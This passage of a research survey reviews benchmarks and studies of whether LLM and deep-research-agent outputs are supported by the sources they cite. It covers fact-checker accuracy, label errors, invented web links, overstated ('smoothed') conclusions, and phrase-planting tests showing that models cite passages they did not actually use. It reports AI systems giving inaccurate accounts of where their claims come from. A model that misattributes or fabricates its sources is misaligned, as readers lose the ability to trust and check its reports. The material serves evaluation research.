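The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. The table compares MiniCheck-7B, using figures from *HalluGuard* (2025), with two systems near the top in November 2026: nimble-v4-max, a decision model, and GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose model.

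| Dataset | MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (mostly answers from supplied passages) | 84.0% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 83.0% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 65.5% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 59.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
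| Average of all 11 datasets | 77.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The best average has risen by only about two points since MiniCheck, although general-purpose models have improved greatly. Model size makes little difference on this benchmark either. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 75.9% for GPT-4o and 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering. Hobbs and Hinson also tested a current frontier model by itself on a tenth of the claims, and it scored 79.6%. They sell GauntletScore, but they published its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score.

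Single figures from other benchmarks need some caution. *ThinknCheck* gives MiniCheck-7B 50.0% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, which would make it no better than chance. Seo and colleagues measured an F1 score of 89.8 for the same model on a cleaned sample from SciFact. The two studies used different measures and subsets, but a gap that large is probably due more to how one of them ran the model.

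Two checkers with similar accuracy can give different support rates. On the same sample of claims, one of GauntletScore's decision models accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and rejected 79.5%. Their balanced accuracy differs by about one point. But if those error rates held for a text in which the source supported 90% of the statements, the first model would report a support rate of about 84% and the second about 74%.

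An evaluator can correct for this bias in principle. If a checker accepts a share *a* of supported statements and a share *b* of unsupported ones, and its measured support rate is *m*, the true rate is (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). But *a* and *b* vary widely between kinds of text. The more lenient model caught 84% of unsupported claims in one dataset and 37% in another. An evaluator therefore needs some human labels for the kind of text under study, and can't just take the error rates from a leaderboard.

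The performance of large models as judges also varies by task. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on 624 citations from deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write reports. No judge was best at both deciding whether a source was relevant and deciding whether it supported the claim. Two of the eight had also helped produce the reference labels, which weakens the test.

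A model that judges claims accurately won't necessarily do as well at the whole fact-checking process. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model at verifying claims, but its lead shrank when the models had to carry out every step.

### When the labels are in doubt

The benchmarks may partly explain the slow progress. Every leading system scores about 60% on ExpertQA, and it would be surprising if such different models all had the same weakness. Faulty or debatable labels are a plausible explanation.

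Seo and colleagues looked for such labels in 1,749 examples, most of them from the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four large models judged each example. The researchers kept the cases in which at least one model disagreed with the human label and three automatic reviews found nothing wrong with its reasoning. Two researchers then read each of the 344 remaining cases. They judged the model wrong in 68, the original label wrong in 117, and the right answer debatable in 159. The wrong and debatable labels together made up about 16% of the 1,749 examples.

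The debatable cases resemble the borderline *Lord of the Rings* and Masters Tournament examples. In one debatable case, a news summary uses "Red Devils" where the article uses "United", and not every reader knows that both names refer to Manchester United. Of the debatable cases, 38% came from missing or indirect information in the document, 30% from ambiguous or vague language, 20% from outside knowledge and 10% from rounding.

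The review changed "unsupported" labels the most. Their number fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. This makes GauntletScore's large lead on AggreFact-CNN harder to interpret, because it rests on only 57 summaries labeled unsupported, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

After the corrections, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, behind several larger models. The correction method may have favoured those models, because it could find a bad label only where a large model's answer differed from the label. Errors that people and large models share therefore remained in the data. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the 16% to the full benchmarks, since they had filtered and balanced their sample. But the leading published systems on LLM-AggreFact are within about a point of each other, so errors on this scale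 could easily change their order.

### Inference over several steps and passages

Some mistakes clearly come from the checkers. In Seo and colleagues' cleaned data, MiniCheck had an F1 score of 82.0 on the examples from LLM-AggreFact, but 74.9 on claims that require combining several facts and 59.3 on claims about complex material such as financial tables. OpenAI's o1, given nine solved examples, scored 85.4, 85.3 and 75.1 on the same three sets. Seo and colleagues closed part of the gap by adding artificial multi-step examples to the training data of a small checker, which raised its scores on the two harder sets from 75.6 to 81.0 and from 58.5 to 66.0.

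*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* reports scores by type of support. It uses questions, answers and citations built from a database of linked facts, so the facts each answer needs are known. Given a few solved examples, GPT-4 scored 74.5 when one citation was enough and 49.2 when the answer depended on a chain of facts from several citations. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, fell only from 68.0 to 65.6, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the reasoning.

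Checkers had even more trouble recognizing partial support. In one example, an answer states that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage mentions only that he stars in the film. Checkers often labeled such answers fully supported, and GPT-4's best score in this category was 52. The researchers also split 200 partly supported answers into smaller facts. Human annotators found 58% of these facts supported, while GPT-4 accepted 84%. Keywords that appear in both the answer and the passage seem to mislead the models when the passage lacks the fact in question.

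Training checkers on the benchmark's own examples raised most scores above 90, but the skill didn't transfer well. One checker scored 93 on the benchmark and 38 on 215 hand-labelled answers from ALCE.

Checkers can also be too strict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines cases in which a system had all the necessary evidence but still answered "not enough information". On claims from Wikipedia, its judge model tended to require an explicit statement where human annotators had accepted an inference. In two other cases, two passages together supported the claim. The judge model gave the right verdict but marked each passage as partial support. The software then withdrew the verdict because it required one passage with full support. These cases are few, but they show that a rule for combining judgments can introduce errors.

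Chu and colleagues try to avoid such errors by having a model read the whole answer and all the source sentences together. The model labels every pair of sentences as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Its F1 score on contradictions was 89.2, compared with 70.0 for a version given one pair at a time. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because people wrote all but 94 of the 3,340 contradictions specially for the dataset. For supporting sentences, the model's score works out at about 76, slightly below the 78 that GPT-4o scored when given seven solved examples.

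### Linking errors to the passages they distort

Most of these methods leave an unsupported sentence without a link to the source, so the reader has to search the whole document to find out whether the model distorted the source or made something up. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, propose error-tolerant attribution, which also links wrong sentences to the source. The task is to select the smallest set of source sentences that helps a reader as much as possible to judge whether the generated sentence is faithful. If the selection is perfect, the reader doesn't need the rest of the document to make that judgment.

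Their example is the sentence "The mayor introduced a new climate initiative earlier this week." The link can be one of five kinds:

- **Evidence:** the source reports that the mayor announced the initiative on Monday.
- **Contradiction:** the mayor denied having any such plans.
- **Near match:** the prime minister announced the initiative.
- **Expected span:** the only passage about the mayor concerns the budget, so a climate initiative would have been mentioned there.
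- **None:** no passage is more relevant than any other.

Two experts sorted the unfaithful sentences from 45 summaries of interviews and meetings. They classed 11% as contradictions, 36% as near matches, 36% as cases with an expected span, and 17% as having no relevant passage. Nearly half of the errors therefore distorted a particular passage, so a reader could find the passage and correct the error. Most of the others were extrapolations, but even these often had an expected span, a passage where a reader would look for the missing support. For the claim about Anne Holt's three children, that passage would be the burial entry.

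Four researchers tested whether the links help by judging 76 summary sentences with and without highlighted source passages. The documents in the collection averaged 950 words. Highlights cut the average time per sentence from 108 to 76 seconds, and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. This was close to a best case because the people who prepared the highlights had seen an explanation of each error, which a real system would not have.

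A smaller test used highlights that Gemini 2.0 Flash selected. These highlights saved almost as much time, cutting it from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The two annotators found them less focused, with some running over several paragraphs. The test covered only 14 documents, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that poor highlights can make people both faster and less accurate.

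The links also help models correct errors. Llama 3.1 8B fully repaired 15% of 20 faulty sentences when given the whole source, and 65% when given only the linked passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku fully repaired 45% with the whole source, 30% with only the linked passages, and 50% with those passages highlighted in context.

### Supported answers with incomplete citations

A low citation score can mean that the answer is wrong or that the model left out a source. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish these cases in *Citation Failure in LLMs*. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. An answer of "1960" is a response failure because no combination of the documents supports it. If the model gives the right date but doesn't cite the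 document about the capital, that is a citation failure. ALCE's strict recall would be 0 in both cases, even though the second answer is correct.

The CiteControl benchmark gives a model about 20 documents and a question. The answer and the necessary documents are known in advance, so scoring doesn't require a checker. The main measure, filtered recall, covers only the questions the model answered correctly. For each one, it measures the share of the necessary documents that appear among the model's first *k* citations. The limit *k* stops models from raising their scores by citing everything.

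Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. Nearly all those with at least three billion parameters had a filtered recall above 95% when one document was enough to answer the question. Questions that needed several documents were harder for all the models. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, GPT-5.2 reached 87%, Qwen3-32B 76% and Llama 3.3 70B 49%. Without the filter, Qwen3-32B would have scored 62%, because ordinary recall would have counted many wrong answers as citation failures.

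The models usually cited too few documents on these questions. They were most likely to cite the document that contained the answer and less likely to cite those needed for earlier steps. In the Congo example, a model would cite the report of the coup and omit the page about the capital. Combining a model's own citations with a search tool's results and the model's internal attention to each document raised average recall for all six models tested.

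A reader who doesn't know that Kinshasa is the capital can't confirm the answer from the cited page, which doesn't say so. An automatic checker could easily miss this omission if, as Ding and colleagues suspect, checkers fill such gaps from memory.

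## How far do models go beyond their sources?

How much a model adds depends largely on how much the source contains and what the user asks for. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the source and vary its length. Deep research agents find their own sources, so studies of them instead measure how often the cited pages support what the agents write.

### Writing from a handful of sentences

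In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on WikiAtomic, a dataset they built from Wikipedia articles on 200 topics. GPT-4o extracted 50 "atomic" sentences from each article, each with a single fact. The models received between 2 and 50 of these sentences and the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic. The researchers split each response into single facts in the same way and used an entailment classifier to identify which ones followed from the supplied sentences.

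In one example, GPT-4o received four facts about the Boeing 717, each in its own sentence: it is a jet airliner, it has two engines, it is a twinjet, and it has two columns of seats. The reply restated all four and added that the aircraft "can accommodate up to 117 passengers". None of the four sentences is about capacity, so the figure is an extrapolation, presumably from the model's memory.

The table gives the share of each model's output that did not follow from the source, for five of the nine models.

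| Model | 10 source sentences | 20 source sentences | 50 source sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 39% | 31% |
| Phi-3 | 76% | 63% | 51% |
| Average of all nine | 44% | 36% | 33% |

When models had 50 source sentences available, none used them all. They tended to skip the later sentences while still adding facts of their own, so running out of material doesn't explain the additions.

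Tao and colleagues also checked the additions against Wikipedia. The models invented most when the source was shortest, and accuracy stopped improving much once the source reached about ten sentences. With a very sparse source, therefore, more of the text comes from elsewhere and less of that material is true. The check can understate accuracy, though, because it counts a true fact as false if Wikipedia doesn't include it.

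Wikipedia topics are also an easy case, because the articles were probably in the models' training data. The researchers tried a harder case by asking about the pro-Palestinian protests at universities in April 2024, which were too recent to be in most of the models' training data. With no source, most models output that they lacked information, but Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral gave confident answers. With two source sentences, every model used them, and some added facts that the sentences didn't contain. With 50 sentences, the models added little. The test covers only one topic, but it resembles asking for a page of prose about an obscure person from a three-line note.

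These models are old, but the same group later repeated the experiment with six models, including two that reason at length before answering, and added articles in Spanish and Danish (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, *Lost-in-the-Later*, 2025). With longer sources in English, most of the models drew 70 to 75% of their facts from the source, much as before. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, drew only about 55% from it.

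The researchers suspect that longer, step-by-step answers drift away from the source. Another possibility is that reasoning models draw more inferences. The classifier labels anything it doesn't identify as entailed as "outside", and the researchers acknowledge that this can include new inferences as well as remembered facts. If the classifier labelled plain restatements correctly, the 45% is therefore an upper estimate of how much these two models extrapolated.

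Material from outside the source became more common towards the end of the answers. The pattern was strongest when the source had only 10 or 20 sentences. A reader who can check only part of such an answer should probably start with the last paragraph.

These figures depend on the wording of the request, which allowed additions. Someone who says "tell me about the Boeing 717" may want to know how many people it carries, even if the source doesn't say. When Tao and colleagues changed the wording to "Using the provided context only" for 20 of the topics, the additions almost disappeared. The 2025 repetition also found that a stricter prompt reduced them. A model can mostly stay within its source when told to, at least on well-known topics.

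### Pages that never existed

A model that searches the web may cite a made-up address that leads nowhere, or a real page that doesn't support the model's claim. Readers can discover the first problem by clicking the link, but they have to read the page to discover the second.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed to open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed and had since gone offline. If there was no copy, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address.

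Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of links failed to open, and 3 to 13% had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research agent. About 10% of the OpenAI agent's links were dead, but most of those led to real pages that had disappeared. Together, the two deep research agents invented links at more than twice the rate of the eight simpler search systems, but that comparison mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links.

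Rao and colleagues seem too confident in describing their estimates of invented web addresses as lower bounds. The archive doesn't hold every page, and their method would count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a tool that runs the same check, so the models could replace bad links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of the final links, often because websites block automated visitors. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed the check.

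*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep research agents by asking them to find papers on calcium binding and report the measurements in them. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cited no invented papers, but citing real papers did not guarantee that the measurements were right. Compared with data that experts had compiled, Opus 4.8 was right on 39.9% of the values and GPT-5.5 on 37.1%, averaged over seven kinds of information. These scores seem to count missing values as well as wrong ones, so they don't show how often the agents stated something false.

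### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* separates these failures on a larger scale. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations to answer 130 questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page covered the claim's subject, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. They used a model to judge the last two tests.

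More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the 14 models, and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right subject for all 11 leading commercial models. Claims were supported much less often, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest at 76.8% and GPT-5 Mini lowest of the commercial models at 38.9%. The contrast was clearest for GPT-5.4. All its links worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of its claims were supported. The three open models mostly failed earlier, producing a report with valid citations for only 17 to 40% of the questions.

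The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain, so the results don't separate extrapolations from contradictions. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a small sample for 14 models and a wide range of subjects.

The way the study assigns citations to sentences may matter even more. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences in that passage that lack a citation. Onweller and colleagues adopted this rule because models often use one reference for several related claims. But a model also mixes its own reasoning with what it has read. Suppose it writes this about the burial register:

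"Two shillings was a low fee. The family was probably poor. The register records the burial on 3 March [register]."

Only the third sentence reports information from the register, and its citation is correct. Under the rule, the register counts as the source for all three sentences, so the judge should reject the first two and the model scores 33%. The ALCE benchmark, which scores citation recall and precision separately, would give the same passage a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1. A reader can tell from those two numbers that the model left two sentences uncited, but could conclude from the single score that it misrepresented its source.

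The low scores still matter, because a reader could make the same mistake as the software. The passage doesn't show which parts are the model's reasoning and which come from the register. But the scores don't measure how often models misreport the pages they cite. A separate score for sentences that carry their own citation would show how much the rule affects the scores.

### Does more searching make it worse?

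In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant, with every score above 92%, but support fell by an average of 42 percentage points between 2 and 150 calls. Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4, with more than half of that drop between 2 and 10 calls. It fell by 22 points for Opus 4.6 and hardly changed after 50 calls.

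The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model given many pages confuses which page contains what. That is plausible, but the experiment changes more than the number of pages. A model that has searched more can write a longer report with more conclusions of its own, and the backward rule would then attach citations to those conclusions. The scores at two calls also probably rest on few citations, since a model that has made only two calls has little to cite. GPT-5.4 scored higher in the main test (47.7%), where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, than it did at 10 calls here, so differences in questions or settings can evidently move the results by ten points or more.

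### Why the published figures disagree

Earlier results look much better. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested deep research agents and ordinary models with a search tool on 100 expert-written research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. The cited page supported 78 to 90% of the cited statements from four commercial deep research agents. The range was wider among the ordinary models. Two Claude models reached 94%, most of the others scored between 74 and 88%, and two of Perplexity's reasoning models scored 39% and 49%.

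Part of the difference comes from which statements are counted. Du and colleagues have a model extract pairs of statements and web addresses from each report, then merge pairs that state the same fact from the same page. This leaves out statements without a citation. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open-source research agents 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they seldom tied their claims to particular sources. One of them still scored 58 for factual accuracy. A measure that ignores uncited statements would not have captured that agent's main weakness, its lack of citations.

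In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at JPMorganChase asked four deep research agents for reports on large American companies and sorted the claims into three groups. The cited page supported 53 to 86% of the claims and did not contain 11 to 34%. For the remaining 3 to 13%, the link was too general, changed too often or could not be opened. Keeping this last group separate is useful because a reader who can't open a page can't tell whether it supports the claim. For all four agents, claims with numbers were supported less often than descriptive ones, at 74% against 89% for Perplexity.

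*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, scores reports against criteria that experts wrote for each of 100 tasks. The citation criteria reward reports for citing primary documents, such as a company's own filings, so a report that accurately cites a newspaper article about those filings could lose marks. The tasks are deliberately hard, since Perplexity took them from requests where users had been unhappy with an earlier answer. Perplexity's own product ranked first, which calls for some caution, although two other judge models also ranked it first. The choice of judge changed the scores a good deal. The leading system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2.

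The same companies' agents appear in several of these studies, though in different versions:

| Agent | Du and colleagues: cited statements supported | Haque and colleagues: claims supported | *DRACO*: citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 86.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 69.6% | 51.5% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 75.6% | 64.6% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 53.2% | Not tested |

OpenAI's agent ranks last in the first column and first in the second. Product updates might explain some of this, and so might the subject, because financial reports contain far more figures than most reports. Whatever the cause, a score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how the same company's agent will do on another kind of report.

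Some studies score whole answers instead of individual statements, which makes the results look even worse. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that 50 to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The two kinds of figure are compatible. If the sources support 90% of a model's statements and the errors are independent, only about 35% of its ten-statement answers will be fully supported (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

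The tests of commercial systems that directly measure support for cited claims thus give results from about 39% to 94%. Differences between models explain part of that range, and the counting rules probably explain much of the rest. The method that gives the highest results leaves out uncited statements, while the one that gives the lowest treats many of them as cited.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

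A report can cite accurately and still go beyond its sources, because its main conclusions often rest on many pages at once. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied this problem in newer systems, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

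One report in the study concluded that a method of generating images from discrete tokens "appears more promising" than an approach based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. The paper reported that people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. A checker that looks for support would find the preference result and could easily accept the claim.

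To measure smoothing, the researchers extract each report's main conclusions. Two agents then search all the documents the report cites, one for evidence that supports each conclusion and the other for anything that limits or contradicts it. A third step groups the evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

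On the largest of the four sets of questions, the results were as follows:

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Every system overstated at least a fifth of its conclusions on every set of questions, so the problem persists in recent models. How serious it is depends on the judge, because an agent told to find qualifications will find some for almost any general statement, and an expert might consider many of them too minor to mention. The severe cases are therefore more informative than the total. Apart from Gemini's, few of the commercial systems' conclusions were severely overstated, and almost none were pure invention.

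The study also gives some reason to doubt that models get worse because they read too much. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but the correlation was modest and of borderline statistical significance. Within any one system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more smoothed than the others, though they should have been if reading too much were the main cause. This isn't a direct test, because Singha Roy and colleagues did not control how much each system searched.

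Systems may smooth partly because they read too little of their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so it must often have relied on the descriptions in search results. The researchers found that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna was also one of the two systems that smoothed least, so whether a model opens its sources can't explain most of the difference between systems.

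In medicine, an overstated conclusion could affect treatment. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models and agents on questions drawn from more than 9,000 systematic reviews by Cochrane, a respected publisher of such reviews. The systems answered using evidence from the open web, without access to the review itself, and the researchers compared each answer with the review's conclusions. The best system had an F1 score of 0.337, where 1 would mean full agreement.

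The low score doesn't mean two thirds of the statements went beyond their sources, because F1 also penalises omissions, and another study may give good support to a statement that the review lacks. Even the two medical experts who tested the scoring agreed only 69% of the time on whether a review supported a statement. The researchers' audit of consumer services is more worrying, because Google's AI Overview, the medical search tool OpenEvidence and similar services scored only 0.361 to 0.522 even though they could find the review online. Some of their conclusions contradicted the review.

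### When a chatbot decides whether to search

Users expect sources in a research report, but in ordinary conversation a chatbot may answer without searching for any. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 584, Grok 4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. One chatbot may therefore answer a question from retrieved pages while another answers it entirely from memory.

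Answering from memory isn't always worse. On a five-point scale, a judge model rated GPT-5.3's factual accuracy at 3.97 when it chose not to search and 3.50 when it chose to search. It was presumably searching for the harder questions, because its score on the questions it had searched for fell to 2.81 when the researchers turned search off. Grok and DeepSeek also did worse without search on the questions they had chosen to search for, while Claude did slightly better. These ratings are rough, since the judge came within one point of human raters only 67 to 77% of the time.

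When the chatbots did search, the pages they cited supported many of their claims. Other claims matched a page that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. A third group matched none of the pages, probably came from memory, and was often inaccurate. The second and third groups look the same to a reader because neither has a citation.

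## Did the model use the source it cites?

The finished text doesn't show whether a model took a statement from the page it cites. Researchers have looked for evidence by changing the model's input to see whether the output changes, and by examining the model's internal computations as it writes.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Later studies build on a definition from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system has retrieved for the model, *a* one document and *s* a statement that cites it. The citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

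- *a* is in *A*, so the document was part of the model's input.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model receives one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife, and it answers "Berlin". Citing the nightlife document would be incorrect, because it doesn't say that Berlin is the capital. Citing the other document is correct, and it is also faithful if the model took the answer from there. But almost any language model can name the capital of Germany without a document. If the model answered from memory and then cited the document because it matched the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which is called post-rationalisation.

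For some systems, the design is enough to answer this question. Wallat and colleagues regard citations as unfaithful by design if the system searches for them after writing the answer, even if it wrote the answer from documents it had retrieved earlier.

The condition that the document was in the input is harder to apply to systems with several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines deep research systems in which one agent reads web pages and makes notes, and another writes the report from those notes and copies their citations. In one case, the note-taking agent invented a procedure for Google's Kubernetes service, including command-line options that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The final report described the procedure more vaguely and kept the citation. The writing agent may never receive the cited page, but the page can still influence the report through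 the notes. For these systems, it makes more sense to apply the three conditions to the whole chain of agents than to the last agent alone.

### The planting test

Causal effect is the hardest condition to check. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant material to the input shouldn't change it, provided the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation, in four steps:

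1. The model answers a real Google query from five Wikipedia passages and marks which words rest on which passage.
2. The researchers copy one of the cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They add it to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer and the model now cites the altered passage for it, the researchers count this as a sign of post-rationalisation.

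The result depended on which passage contained the planted phrase. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had earlier judged that passage relevant without citing it, in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% (116 of 936) when the passage was random.

The paper's abstract reports the highest figure as "up to 57% of the citations". This figure comes from one model and one set of questions, but others have repeated it more broadly, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents it as a finding about current RAG systems in general. It is the share of tests in which a planted phrase attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The researchers counted only the 63 to 70% of tests in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer.

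### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from each sentence.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the encyclopaedia article on him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

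A raw count of such cases can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a run in which the planted words are missing:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For passages that the answer had not cited, the second term is always zero, because removing the four words restores the original input and the model, which was set to always choose the most probable next token, repeats its original answer. For random passages, the researchers had to measure the term. With nothing planted, the model cited a passage from an unrelated question in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

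The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If the evaluator checks only whether such a passage is cited anywhere in the answer, planting lowers the rate from 100% to between 79 and 90%. The rate without planting is 100% because the researchers chose passages that were already cited, so the rate after planting would look alarming without the control. Checking only the sentence that the copied words came from avoids this problem and gives an attributable rate of 11 to 20%.

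The table gives the main results, where the words were planted in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. It also includes three search agents that other researchers trained from the same base model.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Google queries) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
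| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on the three Wikipedia datasets at roughly one cited sentence in seven, but pooling their counts gives 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The much lower rate on RAGTruth could come from its web text or its longer answers, and four datasets aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a model's rate on one dataset may not hold on another.

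These rates are far below the original 57%, and the choice of which tests to count doesn't explain the gap. Even if none of the tests Wallat and colleagues excluded would have produced a citation to the altered passage, the rate over all their tests would still be at least 36% (0.57 × 0.63). The models and citation formats also differ. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, while Qwen had to choose one, so in some of the original cases Command R+ may have added the altered passage without dropping its first citation.

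### Agents rewarded for correct answers

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning that used an automatic check to compare the final answer with a known correct one. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of these rewards depends on whether the citation points to the passage the model used, so an agent can cite the wrong passage without losing reward.

Khan and Bhuyan found that Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any of the four datasets. R-Search did slightly worse on all four, and the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant.

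These results don't show that the training has no effect. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect a change of about seven points, which would halve the base model's rate on NQ. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so a large improvement remains possible. The intervals on RAGTruth are much narrower, so any improvement there is probably small.

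The test conditions were also unusual for these agents. Their developers trained them to search repeatedly, but Khan and Bhuyan turned searching off and gave every model the same five passages, so that the models could differ only in how they cited them. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results therefore cover only the questions each agent answered. They also come from models much smaller than those behind commercial products.

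### Does a moved citation show that the first one was unfaithful?

In the Heath Ledger example, the second citation is clearly bad because the cartoon summary doesn't say that he was in *The Dark Knight*, even though it now contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The first citation could still be faithful. The model may have taken the fact from the Ledger article and then picked a citation in a separate step that depends on matching words. Planting new words would then change which source it cites without changing where the fact came from.

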